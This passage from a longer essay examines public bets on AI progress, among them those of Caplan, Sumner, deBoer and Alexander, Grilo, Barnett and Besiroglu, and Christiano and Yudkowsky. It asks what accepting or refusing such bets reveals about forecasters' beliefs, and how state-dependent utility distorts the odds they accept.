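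Betting against people appeals to him even less. He feels bad when he loses, and if he wins $50 from a friend he feels bad for the friend. A stranger might not pay, but he knows that he would, so bets with strangers are tilted against him. He once saw a tweet by Musk about the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried that he knew was wrong. He imagines that if he had challenged Musk to a bet and won, hostile readers would have demanded bets on everything and taunted him whenever he refused. He doesn't want to make large bets because the money is his wife's too, and winning wouldn't change their lives. He also objects on principle to what he calls the "cult of prediction". He thinks asset prices and business cycles are basically impossible to forecast, and that contests over who forecasts best distract economists from policy.

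A commenter on Sumner's post answered that bets would make the hostile readers pay for their nonsense. That is a decent argument for betting, but it doesn't make Sumner's refusal a sign of doubt. Someone who applied Caplan's norm in October 2024 would have seen Sumner pass up an expected return of 67% and decided that he didn't believe his own forecast, though nothing else about the episode suggests he doubted it.

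Sumner and Caplan are closer on very generous offers. Sumner says he can imagine a bet so favourable that his wife would insist he accept it. Caplan likes to offer terms that remove the usual excuses. In 2017 he made a bet about the end of the world with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity, and he paid in advance so Yudkowsky didn't have to worry about collecting. Caplan says Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples" and that for years none of them tried to make the same bet. Some of Sumner's reasons for refusing bets would still apply to them, such as the bother of betting and what a spouse would think.

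### Waiting for the money

Many AI bets run for years. If the bettors keep their own money until the end, the loser may not pay, and courts in many places won't enforce a gambling debt. If they hand the money to a third party at the start, neither of them can use it in the meantime.

Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, collects the stakes at the start of a bet. Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that both sides must put up the same sum, at least $200 each, for at least two years. The winnings go to the winner's chosen charity, a restriction that keeps the site legal in the United States. The foundation keeps half of the investment returns. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk calculates that over 30 years, with 2% inflation and a 4% real return, this is like a fee of 41% of the pot.

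The fee creates its own no-bet range. A pot of $400 less 41% is worth about $235 to the winner's charity, so someone who would otherwise have invested $200 for that charity needs to be at least 85% sure of winning (200/235). The person on the other side needs the same confidence, so anyone whose credence is between 15% and 85% should refuse both sides. If a trusted friend held and invested the money for free, as jefftk suggests, the range would almost disappear.

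Some people won't bet on any terms. Islam and a number of Protestant churches forbid gambling, so a devout researcher's refusal isn't evidence of what they believe about AI. Others dislike gambling, or avoid it because a relative gambled too much. A public figure may also refuse because people remember a lost bet much longer than a mistaken forecast hedged with "probably".

### How far should a refusal move an onlooker?

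Sumner and Caplan in effect disagree about how often sincere forecasters refuse to bet. Neither has measured this, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose an onlooker thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sincere, meaning that their credence is roughly what they claim, or bluffing. If 80% of sincere forecasters and 95% of bluffers would refuse a certain bet, a refusal is 80/95, or 0.84, times as likely from a sincere forecaster as from a bluffer. Multiplying the onlooker's starting odds of 1 to 1 by this likelihood ratio gives 0.84 to 1, so the refusal lowers the probability that the forecaster is sincere only slightly, from 50% to 46%. If only 30% of sincere forecasters would refuse, and still 95% of bluffers, the ratio is 0.32 and the probability falls to 24%.

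In both cases, an acceptance would change the onlooker's view more than a refusal, because most people would refuse anyway. When 80% of the sincere and 95% of bluffers refuse, 20% and 5% accept, so an acceptance raises the onlooker's probability that the person is sincere from 50% to 80%. In the other case, it rises to 93%.

The right figure depends on who is refusing. Professional traders bet all day, so if one of them won't bet on a confident forecast, colleagues have reason to wonder whether the trader believes it. Sumner would probably refuse whatever he believed. Repeated refusals by one person are also weaker evidence than they seem. If ten refusals were independent, each with a ratio of 0.84, they would lower the onlooker's 50% to 15%. But Sumner would refuse all ten bets for the same few reasons, so the last nine refusals add almost nothing to the first.

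Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk are an extreme case because Musk never replied. Sumner guessed that Musk would most likely have ignored a challenge from him, and the same was probably true of Marcus's first offer, for $1 million. If Musk would ignore that offer 97% of the time when sincere and 99% of the time when bluffing, his silence lowers an onlooker's estimate that he is sincere from 50% to 49.5%. The $10 million offer was harder to miss, because the Wall Street Journal asked his staff about it. If the chances of silence were 90% and 98% for that offer, the estimate would fall from 50% to 48%. Even if Musk sincerely gave his forecast a 55% chance, accepting would have meant, by his own estimate, a 45% chance of losing publicly to one of his critics.

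### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

When Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander to a bet in February 2026, he deliberately chose economic measures. In the passage that Kling quotes, he argues that terms like AGI have no scientific definition and let people change the criteria later, while unemployment and output are more or less objective. He also set very wide limits. The stock market could more than triple or fall by 60%, and employment in professional and business services could fall by 35%, and he would still win. But he would lose if any one of the seventeen conditions failed.

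His 60% on Manifold surprised several traders, since most of the conditions seemed nearly certain to hold. A companion market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, prices the conditions separately. A commenter there put the individual prices at 87% to 92%. If each condition had a 90% chance and they were independent, all seventeen would hold only 17% of the time. But they are far from independent, because anything that made one fail, such as an AI boom or a depression, would probably make several fail.

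Much of the doubt about deBoer comes from a single condition, that no occupational category may lose half its jobs. It has traded at 71%, and the full set of conditions can't be more likely to hold than this one. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on every item but this one, because some official categories are small enough that one could halve. Traders on Manifold couldn't agree whether "category" meant broad groups or narrow occupations such as interpreters and translators. Under the narrow reading, deBoer could lose because of translators alone, even if the economy as a whole looked normal.

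Alexander answered that his median for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this profound might take a few years more. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes the reply and describes it as accepting the wager if the term were longer, but TBPN Digest's summary of deBoer's interview describes Alexander as having "balked".

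Readers can check whether he was being inconsistent by comparing the three-year bet with the forecasts he published in June. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2034, which implies about 29% by February 2029 if the probability rises evenly between those years. But on Astral Codex Ten he also gives only a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI is actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs, will be shorter than three years. By his definition AGI had not yet arrived in June 2026, so such a change could happen before the bet ended only if the gap were that short. If the gap doesn't depend on the date of AGI, his forecasts imply at most a 7% chance of that (0.29 × 0.25). Even if the earliest arrivals always came with the shortest gaps, the chance couldn't be more than 25%.

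DeBoer could lose the bet over something much milder. But to expect a profit at even money, Alexander needed to be more than 50% sure that at least one condition would fail. He would have to believe both that AGI by February 2029 was certain to make one fail and that there was a 30% chance of one failing without AGI. The first belief would be strange for someone who expects diffusion to be slow. If he agreed with the Manifold traders, he would expect to lose $1,000 by accepting. So refusing even money doesn't contradict his forecasts, and accepting would have been harder to reconcile with them.

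DeBoer had picked Alexander partly for his role in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI overtakes people by about the end of 2027. Alexander says that he put the chance of such fast progress at only about 20%, and said so at the time. The three-year bet therefore tested a forecast he hadn't made. He would almost certainly have refused it whether he believed his stated forecast or privately expected very little from AI. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the refusal is almost no evidence of which he believed.

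One reader made a similar mistake about the June forecasts, arguing that a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 committed Alexander to a bet at 3 to 1 that employment in knowledge work would collapse by the end of that year. Others pointed out that this ignored the diffusion gap. Someone who seems to be Alexander replied that he wasn't sure employment would collapse at all, and that another reader was offering better odds. Better odds elsewhere are another reason to turn down a bet, even one a person thinks is profitable.

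His counteroffer is better evidence than his refusal, since someone who was only bluffing would have less reason to propose a bet of his own. He also isn't averse to betting, as Caplan credited him on Econlib in 2016 for ending an essay on Trump with a list of possible bets. But the counteroffer's value as evidence depends on what "the same bet" means over ten years. Three years of ordinary growth wouldn't reach deBoer's upper limit on output, but ten years at slightly over 3% a year would exceed it. DeBoer's 20% limit on productivity growth would be even easier to exceed, since productivity would pass it within seven years at the 2.7% rate that TBPN Digest gives for 2025.

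With those limits unchanged, Alexander could win in 2036 without any AGI. If he and deBoer raised them in proportion, Alexander would be taking a real risk, because his most likely scenario has AI automating more than half of jobs only in the late 2030s. Nobody seems to have settled which version Alexander meant. DeBoer hadn't accepted either one when he gave his interview a few days later. It would be just as unfair to conclude from this that he doubted his own scepticism.

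DeBoer's challenge would have been a much better test of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Precariat Musings quotes his prediction, made that same week, that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. If he believed that, an even-money bet against a normal economy in 2029 should have looked very attractive to him. The diffusion gap would have been a less convincing excuse for refusing it, though he might still have had Sumner's reasons.

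### Vasco Grilo's offers

Around the start of 2025, Vasco Grilo offered an even-money, inflation-adjusted $10,000 bet to people on the Effective Altruism Forum whose AI timelines were much shorter than those of most experts. If superintelligent AI, as defined in a Metaculus question, arrived by the end of 2028, he would pay the month after it arrived. Otherwise, the other person would pay him in January 2029. He had also proposed similar bets to some prominent people who worry about AI, but without success. He thought this was probably because people did not actually believe in short timelines.

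He may have been right about some of them, but the terms suited only people who thought superintelligence was more likely than not by 2028. Alexander's timelines are short by most people's standards, but he would still have had good reason to refuse. Grilo accepted this and offered to move the date for anyone with a later median.

Doubt about payment was harder to deal with. Let p be the chance of superintelligence by the deadline and r the chance that Grilo's payment would then arrive. If the other person is certain to pay when they lose, their average gain, as a share of the stake, is

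p × r − (1 − p).

Grilo worked through an example with p at 60% and r at 80%, which gives a gain of 8%, or $800. The break-even probability is 1/(1 + r), so it is 50% if payment is certain, 56% if r is 80%, and 80% if r is 25%. Grilo conceded that no date would suit someone who was pessimistic enough about getting paid. (Money that arrives but has lost its value after transformative AI has much the same effect.)

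One critic of the offer, who expected superintelligence to be bad news, wanted the money first. Grilo would pay $10,000 immediately and get it back with a premium in January 2029 if the critic was still alive and the question hadn't resolved. The critic would have rejected a premium of $10,000 but started to consider one of $5,000.

Another critic asked why anyone worried about AI would risk $10,000 on a bet when they could donate it to AI safety. Grilo answered that the bet moves money, on average, from the loser's favourite charities to the winner's. He also thought that a dollar should do about as much good in one year as in another, because large donors ought to shift their spending towards the better years. This seems too optimistic, because someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 has an unusually strong reason to spend money before then, and large donors may not have enough staff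 to spend all their money well in that time.

These objections weaken Grilo's inference more than Sumner's reasons would. Hassle and a dislike of gambling affect sincere forecasters and bluffers alike, but the fear that a win will go unpaid and the wish to spend the money now are stronger in people who truly expect superintelligence soon. Sincere believers might therefore refuse this bet at least as often as bluffers do.

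Grilo has also suggested a bet that avoids most of these problems. He would pay $10,000 if American unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027, and receive $5,000 if it didn't. The other side only needs to think there is a one-third chance of unemployment that high, official statistics decide the result, and money would still be useful at 9% unemployment. A refusal would be real evidence if it came from someone who has predicted mass unemployment by 2027, but not if it came from someone who has only predicted AGI.

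People on the other side of the debate make the same complaint about sceptics. In a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR*, Colbourn, who took Grilo's bet about human extinction, says he wants people who are sure that AI poses no near-term danger to bet on it. He had offered to bet as much as $250,000. Grilo stopped at €10,000, more likely because he didn't want to risk a quarter of a million dollars than because he doubted his own view.

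## How well does the wording of a bet capture the forecast in dispute?

Nobody can settle a bet on whether "transformative AI is near", so people bet on something they can check, such as an exam score or a growth figure. Such a bet is evidence of what someone believes about transformative AI only to the extent that this belief correlates with the outcome they bet on.

Suppose Ana gives transformative AI by 2035 a 70% chance and Ben gives it 10%. They agree that an AI system has a 95% chance of passing a certain exam by 2028 if transformative AI is coming by 2035, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Ana therefore gives a pass a 90.5% chance (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80%), and Ben gives it 81.5%. Their 60-point disagreement about transformative AI produces only a nine-point disagreement about the exam.

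A pass would hardly change their minds. It is only 1.2 times as likely (95/80) if transformative AI is coming as it is if it isn't, so Ben would go from 10% to 12%. A failure is four times as likely if transformative AI isn't coming, so Ana would go from 70% to 37%. An easy test is mostly informative when AI fails it. Ana and Ben could bet on something that would test their disagreement better, such as a year of 10% economic growth, but they might have to wait until the 2030s for the result.

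### Seven conditions

In the spring of 2022, a LessWrong post claimed a better than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by January 1, 2026, at even money, or by January 1, 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

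Barnett later went through the list and was shocked at how badly he had judged most of it:

| Condition | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | Guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A lab trains one model with over 10^30 operations, or with computing worth $1 billion | Computing for training was doubling every six months, which was easily fast enough |
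| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | A wrong program could pass all the checks |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was probably easier than he had thought |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed | He still thought he was right about this one |
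| A self-driving Tesla makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Self-driving was already quite good, and most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. To expect to break even, Helm-Burger had to be at least 75% sure that two or more of the events would happen, while Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet.

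The "no more than one" rule made the list much less demanding than it looks. If the seven events were independent and each had a 23% chance, two or more would happen about half the time. At 34% each, that rises to about three-quarters of the time. Like deBoer's seventeen conditions, though, these events tend to go together. In the extreme case where either all seven happen or none do, a 23% chance for each would mean only a 23% chance of losing.

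The events also differed a lot in difficulty. Barnett and Besiroglu could lose the bet if AI did well enough on two written tests, even if no robot could handle dishes.

Barnett's first setback came in June 2022, when Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the test, including those of its creators, but now he downloaded it and found many simple problems, some of which existing software could already solve. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

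By November he thought he would probably lose, and in March 2023 he conceded. GPT-4 had just come out with a high average on MMLU, but nobody had shown that it scored over 80% on every task, so his concession was a forecast. He had complained that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the first deadline. Readers who later reviewed the bet judged that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not the robot and Tesla conditions.

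### What the loss showed about timelines

On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett attributes the loss to his timelines being too long and to not having thought carefully about the milestones. Only the first is a mistake about when AI will transform the world.

An onlooker might have given the LessWrong alarm a 30% chance of being right. If they thought two of the events were 95% likely if the alarm was right and 40% likely if it was wrong, the loss should raise their estimate to 50%. If they then looked at the tests and decided that two events had been 85% likely even if the alarm was wrong, their estimate should be only 32%.

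People who lose a bet have a motive to say the test was easy, so this defence deserves some suspicion. But Barnett had made part of it in advance. When he announced the two bets, he wrote that there was "a huge gap" between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy.

He moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought he should have shortened his timelines much more, because he had lost a bet meant to test the claim of danger in three to seven years. But the bet was much better suited to refuting that claim than to confirming it. The alarm would have looked foolish if six of the seven events had still not happened in 2026, but two test scores are not enough to show that it was right.

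Offering even money on this list by 2026 means giving AI a substantial chance of impressive feats within four years. Other readers concluded from the odds alone that this amounted to having short timelines, but Barnett didn't think the feats would lead quickly to AGI.

The terms also did not test the alarm fairly. Its author had claimed a probability of about 30%, and a critic noted that someone could agree with every word and still refuse to bet at 50% or 75%. Barnett answered that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so a believer should think them much more likely than 30%. How much more likely depends on what the believer expects if the alarm is false. Someone who thinks the alarm is 30% likely to be true, and the two events 95% likely if it is, can put the events at 75% overall only by thinking them 66% likely even if the alarm is false. The alarm's author also argued that AI could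 become dangerous by being extremely good at software while cars and robots still worked poorly in the physical world.

Another reader asked whether the small number of takers showed what people with short timelines actually believed. Barnett gave a more charitable explanation, that few people had realized how weak the tests were.

### Five pictures

Scott Alexander's bet on image generation was narrower. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but if asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it was liable to put it on the astronaut. Alexander thought a few months of research would fix most problems of this kind. A reader called Vitor thought they occurred because such systems lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might require human-level AI.

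Alexander and his opponent bet $100 at even money. On June 1, 2025, the best image model would get five prompts, including "a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth", and ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), giving Google's Imagen three out of five. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. After readers objected, Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge, asked his professional raters to judge the same pictures. They gave Imagen one out of five because, for instance, the robot didn't look much like a farmer and its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

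In January 2024, Chen, the bet's judge, gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Forecasters had put the chance that a model would satisfy him in 2023 at 90%, according to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022). That forecast depended on how Chen would judge the images as well as on what image models could do.

The bet ended in June 2025, when ChatGPT's 4o model got all five scenes right at the first attempt. Gwern, the judge named in the terms, agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander had originally expected most of the problems to disappear within months. But after he withdrew his first claim, the next pictures he scored three out of five in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* date from December 2024, which was later than he had forecast but within the bet's three-year term.

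The terms were also generous in allowing ten attempts per prompt. A model that gets any given scene right one time in ten, more or less by luck, would have a 65% chance of at least one correct picture per prompt, and so about a 77% chance of winning the bet. A commenter on a 2022 post by Marcus, apparently Vitor, says he realized soon after making the bet that taking the best of ten made the task too easy, but that he wouldn't back out over it. Luck doesn't explain the final result, since 4o didn't need the extra attempts.

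Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that AI has mastered "compositionality", the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have got into the training data. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other odd characters, it failed four times in a row.

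Memorized prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus also found that 4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander published a failure on a harder prompt of his own. The two men largely agree about what 4o can draw, but disagree about whether its failures show a lack of understanding or something more like the limits of human working memory. Five pictures couldn't settle that. Marcus proposed a new bet that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This is closer to their disagreement, but they would need to agree on what counts as easy.

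### Exams and the world economy

Bryan Caplan went into a bet about exams with the very broad belief that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm. As Caplan (2023) reports in *AI Bet!*, Barnett bet him $500 at even money that by January 30, 2029, an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett chooses the AI, which can take each exam only once, and Alex Tabarrok hears any appeal about a flawed exam or unfair marking.

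One reader said that AI was on course to be extremely useful, but that he might not take Barnett's side of the bet because passing exams has little economic value and companies might not train AI to do it.

Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Its 73 out of 100 would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan suspected that his blog post had got into the training data, but friends who knew the field assured him that it hadn't. He describes the same result on a different exam in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

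Caplan (2023) had expected GPT to earn a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He would lose his bet if it got A's on at least five of six exams. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, that would happen about 11% of the time. His forecast therefore implies that he was about 89% sure of winning, which could not be inferred from a bet at even money. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me" and lowered his chance of winning to between 10% and 15%. He still refused to concede, partly because inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe.

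Although the exam changed Caplan's mind about the software long before the deadline, it doesn't seem to have changed his view of the economy much. When he later made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to make things "extremely crazy", he still thought AI would take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. Under the terms given in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

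Karnofsky's break-even probability is 17%. Output would need to grow by about 7% a year for 20 years to quadruple, which is hard to imagine without something like transformative AI, so this bet captures the larger disagreement much better than a bet on a set of midterms does. But Karnofsky could also win without transformative AI, for example if a nuclear war halved world output. Caplan alone decides whether it is plausible that output crossed either threshold, and the bet may take 20 years to resolve.

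Bettors can also set terms so strict that the event they fear could happen without settling the bet. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch admit that good criteria for a crash were hard to find. Their condition for Anthropic's revenue would not be met even if that revenue fell by 90% from its level in the third quarter of 2026 and stayed that low for a year.

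### 8% against 16%

In November 2021, longtime AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled reasonably soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that he gave an 8% chance that, in one of the years 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

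In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. Yudkowsky had given this outcome a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so it was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should now be 67% confident that Yudkowsky is the better guide, while one who had been 90% confident in Christiano should still be 82% confident in him. If no AI had won gold, the first onlooker's confidence in Christiano should have risen only from 50% to 52%, because that outcome was only 1.1 times as likely on his forecast (92% against 84%). Christiano expressed these results as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if AI won and an eighth of a bit for himself if it didn't.

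Both men had expected AI to fail. Yudkowsky won the exchange because he gave it a better chance than Christiano did, which doesn't show that he forecast the olympiad well. A forecaster who said 80% would have given the result five times the probability he did. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, did worse than either man. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament they gave gold by July 2025 a 2.3% chance. Experts in the field gave it 8.6%, about the same as Christiano.

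Even a factor of two may be too large an update. One reader of the exchange thought a gold should shift an observer's trust by about 5%, because neither man had put much work into the question. Another said the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, not their whole theories of AI. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

He had written down beforehand how a gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to about 50%. The first change doubles the odds, which implies that he thought a gold was about twice as likely in a world where transformative AI comes by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. He also listed questions on which a gold would barely change his view, such as whether progress is smooth in areas that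 attract heavy investment, since few people had invested in automated proof.

Christiano's 8% forecast partly reflected things other than his view of AI, as he explains in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He first thought a gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking up some olympiad problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any new AI result. He also says he would have given 10% if an attempt later in 2025 had counted, which Yudkowsky's original wording seemed to allow.

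The medal also depended on which problems the organizers set. Both systems solved the same five of the six. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), all five were significantly easier than the hardest problem that an earlier Google system had solved in 2024, and the sixth was significantly harder. The two systems' failure on the sixth is consistent with Christiano's forecast, which gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) instead stresses that both companies used general-purpose language models without tools, and takes this as a sign of large gains in other kinds of reasoning. A bet on medals would resolve the same way whether the winner was a specialized theorem prover that had a lucky year or a general system that had learned to reason.

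*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet against Michael Vassar, who asked his opponent how winning such bets could change people's minds. His opponent thought that little of fundamental importance would be left once AI could beat people at mathematics. Someone who shares that view should change their timelines a great deal because of the 2025 result. But that view is a large part of the dispute, and the bet's terms didn't include it.

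### Do people with different timelines predict different scores?

A bet on benchmark scores captures a dispute about AI timelines to some extent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Those who expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. So people with different timelines can take opposite sides of a benchmark bet, and the result is some evidence about timelines.

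This is weak evidence, because the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmarks related to AI research, people with later timelines averaged 0.059 and people with earlier timelines averaged −0.014, on a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The comparison also covers a narrow range of timelines. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% expected them by 2040, so few of them had what most people would call long timelines. Epoch AI mentions two forecasters who are much further apart. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued for several decades. They differ crucially on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Two such people could find nothing to bet on because they predict the same benchmark score, yet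 still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

Longer records haven't solved the problem so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on AI, giving the observed results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, against the superforecasters' 9.7%. But across all 38 settled questions, on subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100.

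A bet on revenue may not separate people with very short timelines from sceptics, even if revenue reflects AI's usefulness to customers better than test scores do. The median respondent in Epoch AI's review predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. Most respondents had very short timelines, but their low revenue forecasts could easily have put them on the same side of a bet as a sceptic.

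## Can odds be read as probabilities when the outcome changes what money is worth?

The break-even formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a bettor whether or not the event happens, which is often untrue for people who buy insurance. Suppose Dana pays $500 for a policy that will pay her $40,000 if she falls seriously ill this year. She would break even on average if her chance of falling ill were 1.25%, but she puts it at 0.5%, so she expects to lose $300 on average. She buys the policy anyway because if she falls ill she will have bills and no salary, and will need each dollar much more than she does now. Someone who read her purchase as an ordinary bet would conclude that she puts her chance of falling ill at 1.25% or higher, at least two and a half times her actual estimate.

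Economists call it state-dependent utility when the same sum is worth more to a person in one outcome (or "state") than in another. Illness, for example, can make money worth less because it stops people from enjoying many of the things money buys. Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo estimated in 2013 that older Americans with more chronic diseases get less out of extra spending.

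### The formula for small bets

Say that an extra dollar is worth v₁ to someone if the event happens and v₀ if it doesn't. She gives the event a probability p, and a bet would have her risk an amount a to win an amount b. If the stakes are small, she should accept as long as

p × b × v₁ ≥ (1 − p) × a × v₀.

The most she should risk per dollar of winnings is therefore

a/b = (p × v₁) / ((1 − p) × v₀).

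Only the ratio k = v₁/v₀ matters. If k is 1, this is the ordinary break-even formula. Otherwise her acceptable odds are her true odds multiplied by k.

Nadia and Omar both give transformative AI by 2035 a 50% chance. Nadia expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to her after it arrives, so her acceptable odds are 1 to 10, and she bets like someone who gives it a 9% chance (1/11). Omar expects a dollar to be worth three times as much to him, so his acceptable odds are 3 to 1, and he bets like someone who gives it a 75% chance.

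Nadia and Omar assign the same probability to transformative AI, but at even money Nadia would gladly bet against it and Omar would gladly bet on it. An onlooker would mistake her for a sceptic and him for an enthusiast. Nadia would bet on transformative AI at even money only if she were at least 91% sure it would happen.

An observer who doesn't know k can infer very little about a bettor's credence from the price they accept. If someone will pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 after transformative AI, their credence is 25% if k is 1, 77% if k is 0.1, and 10% if k is 3.

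The engineer is another example. Her wealth if the AI business crashed would be a quarter of what it would be if the business thrived, so with logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth four times as much to her in a crash. By the formula, she should accept her bet on a crash if the probability of one is above 5%. The full calculation puts the threshold at 6%, which is close given that a win would raise her wealth by half.

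De Finetti wanted small stakes so that a bettor's attitude to risk wouldn't distort the odds. Small stakes don't help with k, because even a cent would be worth a tenth as much to Nadia after transformative AI. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a paper from the 1980s, Kadane and Winkler argued that utilities can affect the probabilities people seem to hold in ways other than through the payments used to elicit them. In related work, they added the condition that a person's fortune, apart from the payments, must not depend on the event. Few people could meet that condition for transformative AI.

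### What would a dollar be worth after transformative AI?

OpenAI has warned its investors that it may be difficult to know what role money will play after AGI. There are reasonable arguments both that a dollar will be worth less to people and that it will be worth more.

An extra dollar could be worth less if AI makes people richer. If AI does most of the work and people can afford ten times as much as they can now, they will already have most of what they want and will spend an extra dollar on something they care less about. With logarithmic utility, Nadia is right to value that dollar at a tenth of what it is worth to her now if she expects to spend ten times as much at today's prices.

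Cheap goods alone wouldn't have this effect. If Nadia's income stayed the same and all prices fell by 90%, each dollar would buy ten times as much, but each purchase would matter a tenth as much to her. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly. If the stakes were adjusted for inflation, however, as Vasco Grilo's were, her winnings would shrink along with prices and be worth a tenth as much after all. (If AI killed everyone, money would be worth nothing.)

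Money could become more valuable after AGI if people lose their wages. Suppose Omar is a translator with few savings. If AI does his job for less, his salary may disappear, while the income goes to the owners of computers, land and companies. If he then had to live on a third of what he spends now, a dollar would be worth three times as much to him. Returns on capital might also be very high, so money that arrived early in the boom could grow quickly. In a December 2024 LessWrong essay, L Rudolf L argued that capital will matter more after AGI because its owners will be able to buy results directly, without having to find and persuade talented people.

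Nadia and Omar could both be right about the same economy. She might own shares in AI companies while he has only his salary. If he bought enough of those shares, his k would fall too.

Most people are less certain than Nadia or Omar about what a dollar will be worth. Suppose someone thinks that, if transformative AI arrives, k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3. The formula should use the average, 1.55, so at a credence of 50% they should bet as if their credence were 61%. A chance of ending up poor counts for more than an equal chance of ending up rich, because money matters much more to the poor.

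The date of payment also matters. Scott Alexander expects years to pass between AGI and its full effect on jobs, so by his forecasts a bet settled in the month AGI arrived would pay out while money was still worth about what it is now. The same is true of most bets on exams and benchmarks, including the ones Matthew Barnett lost.

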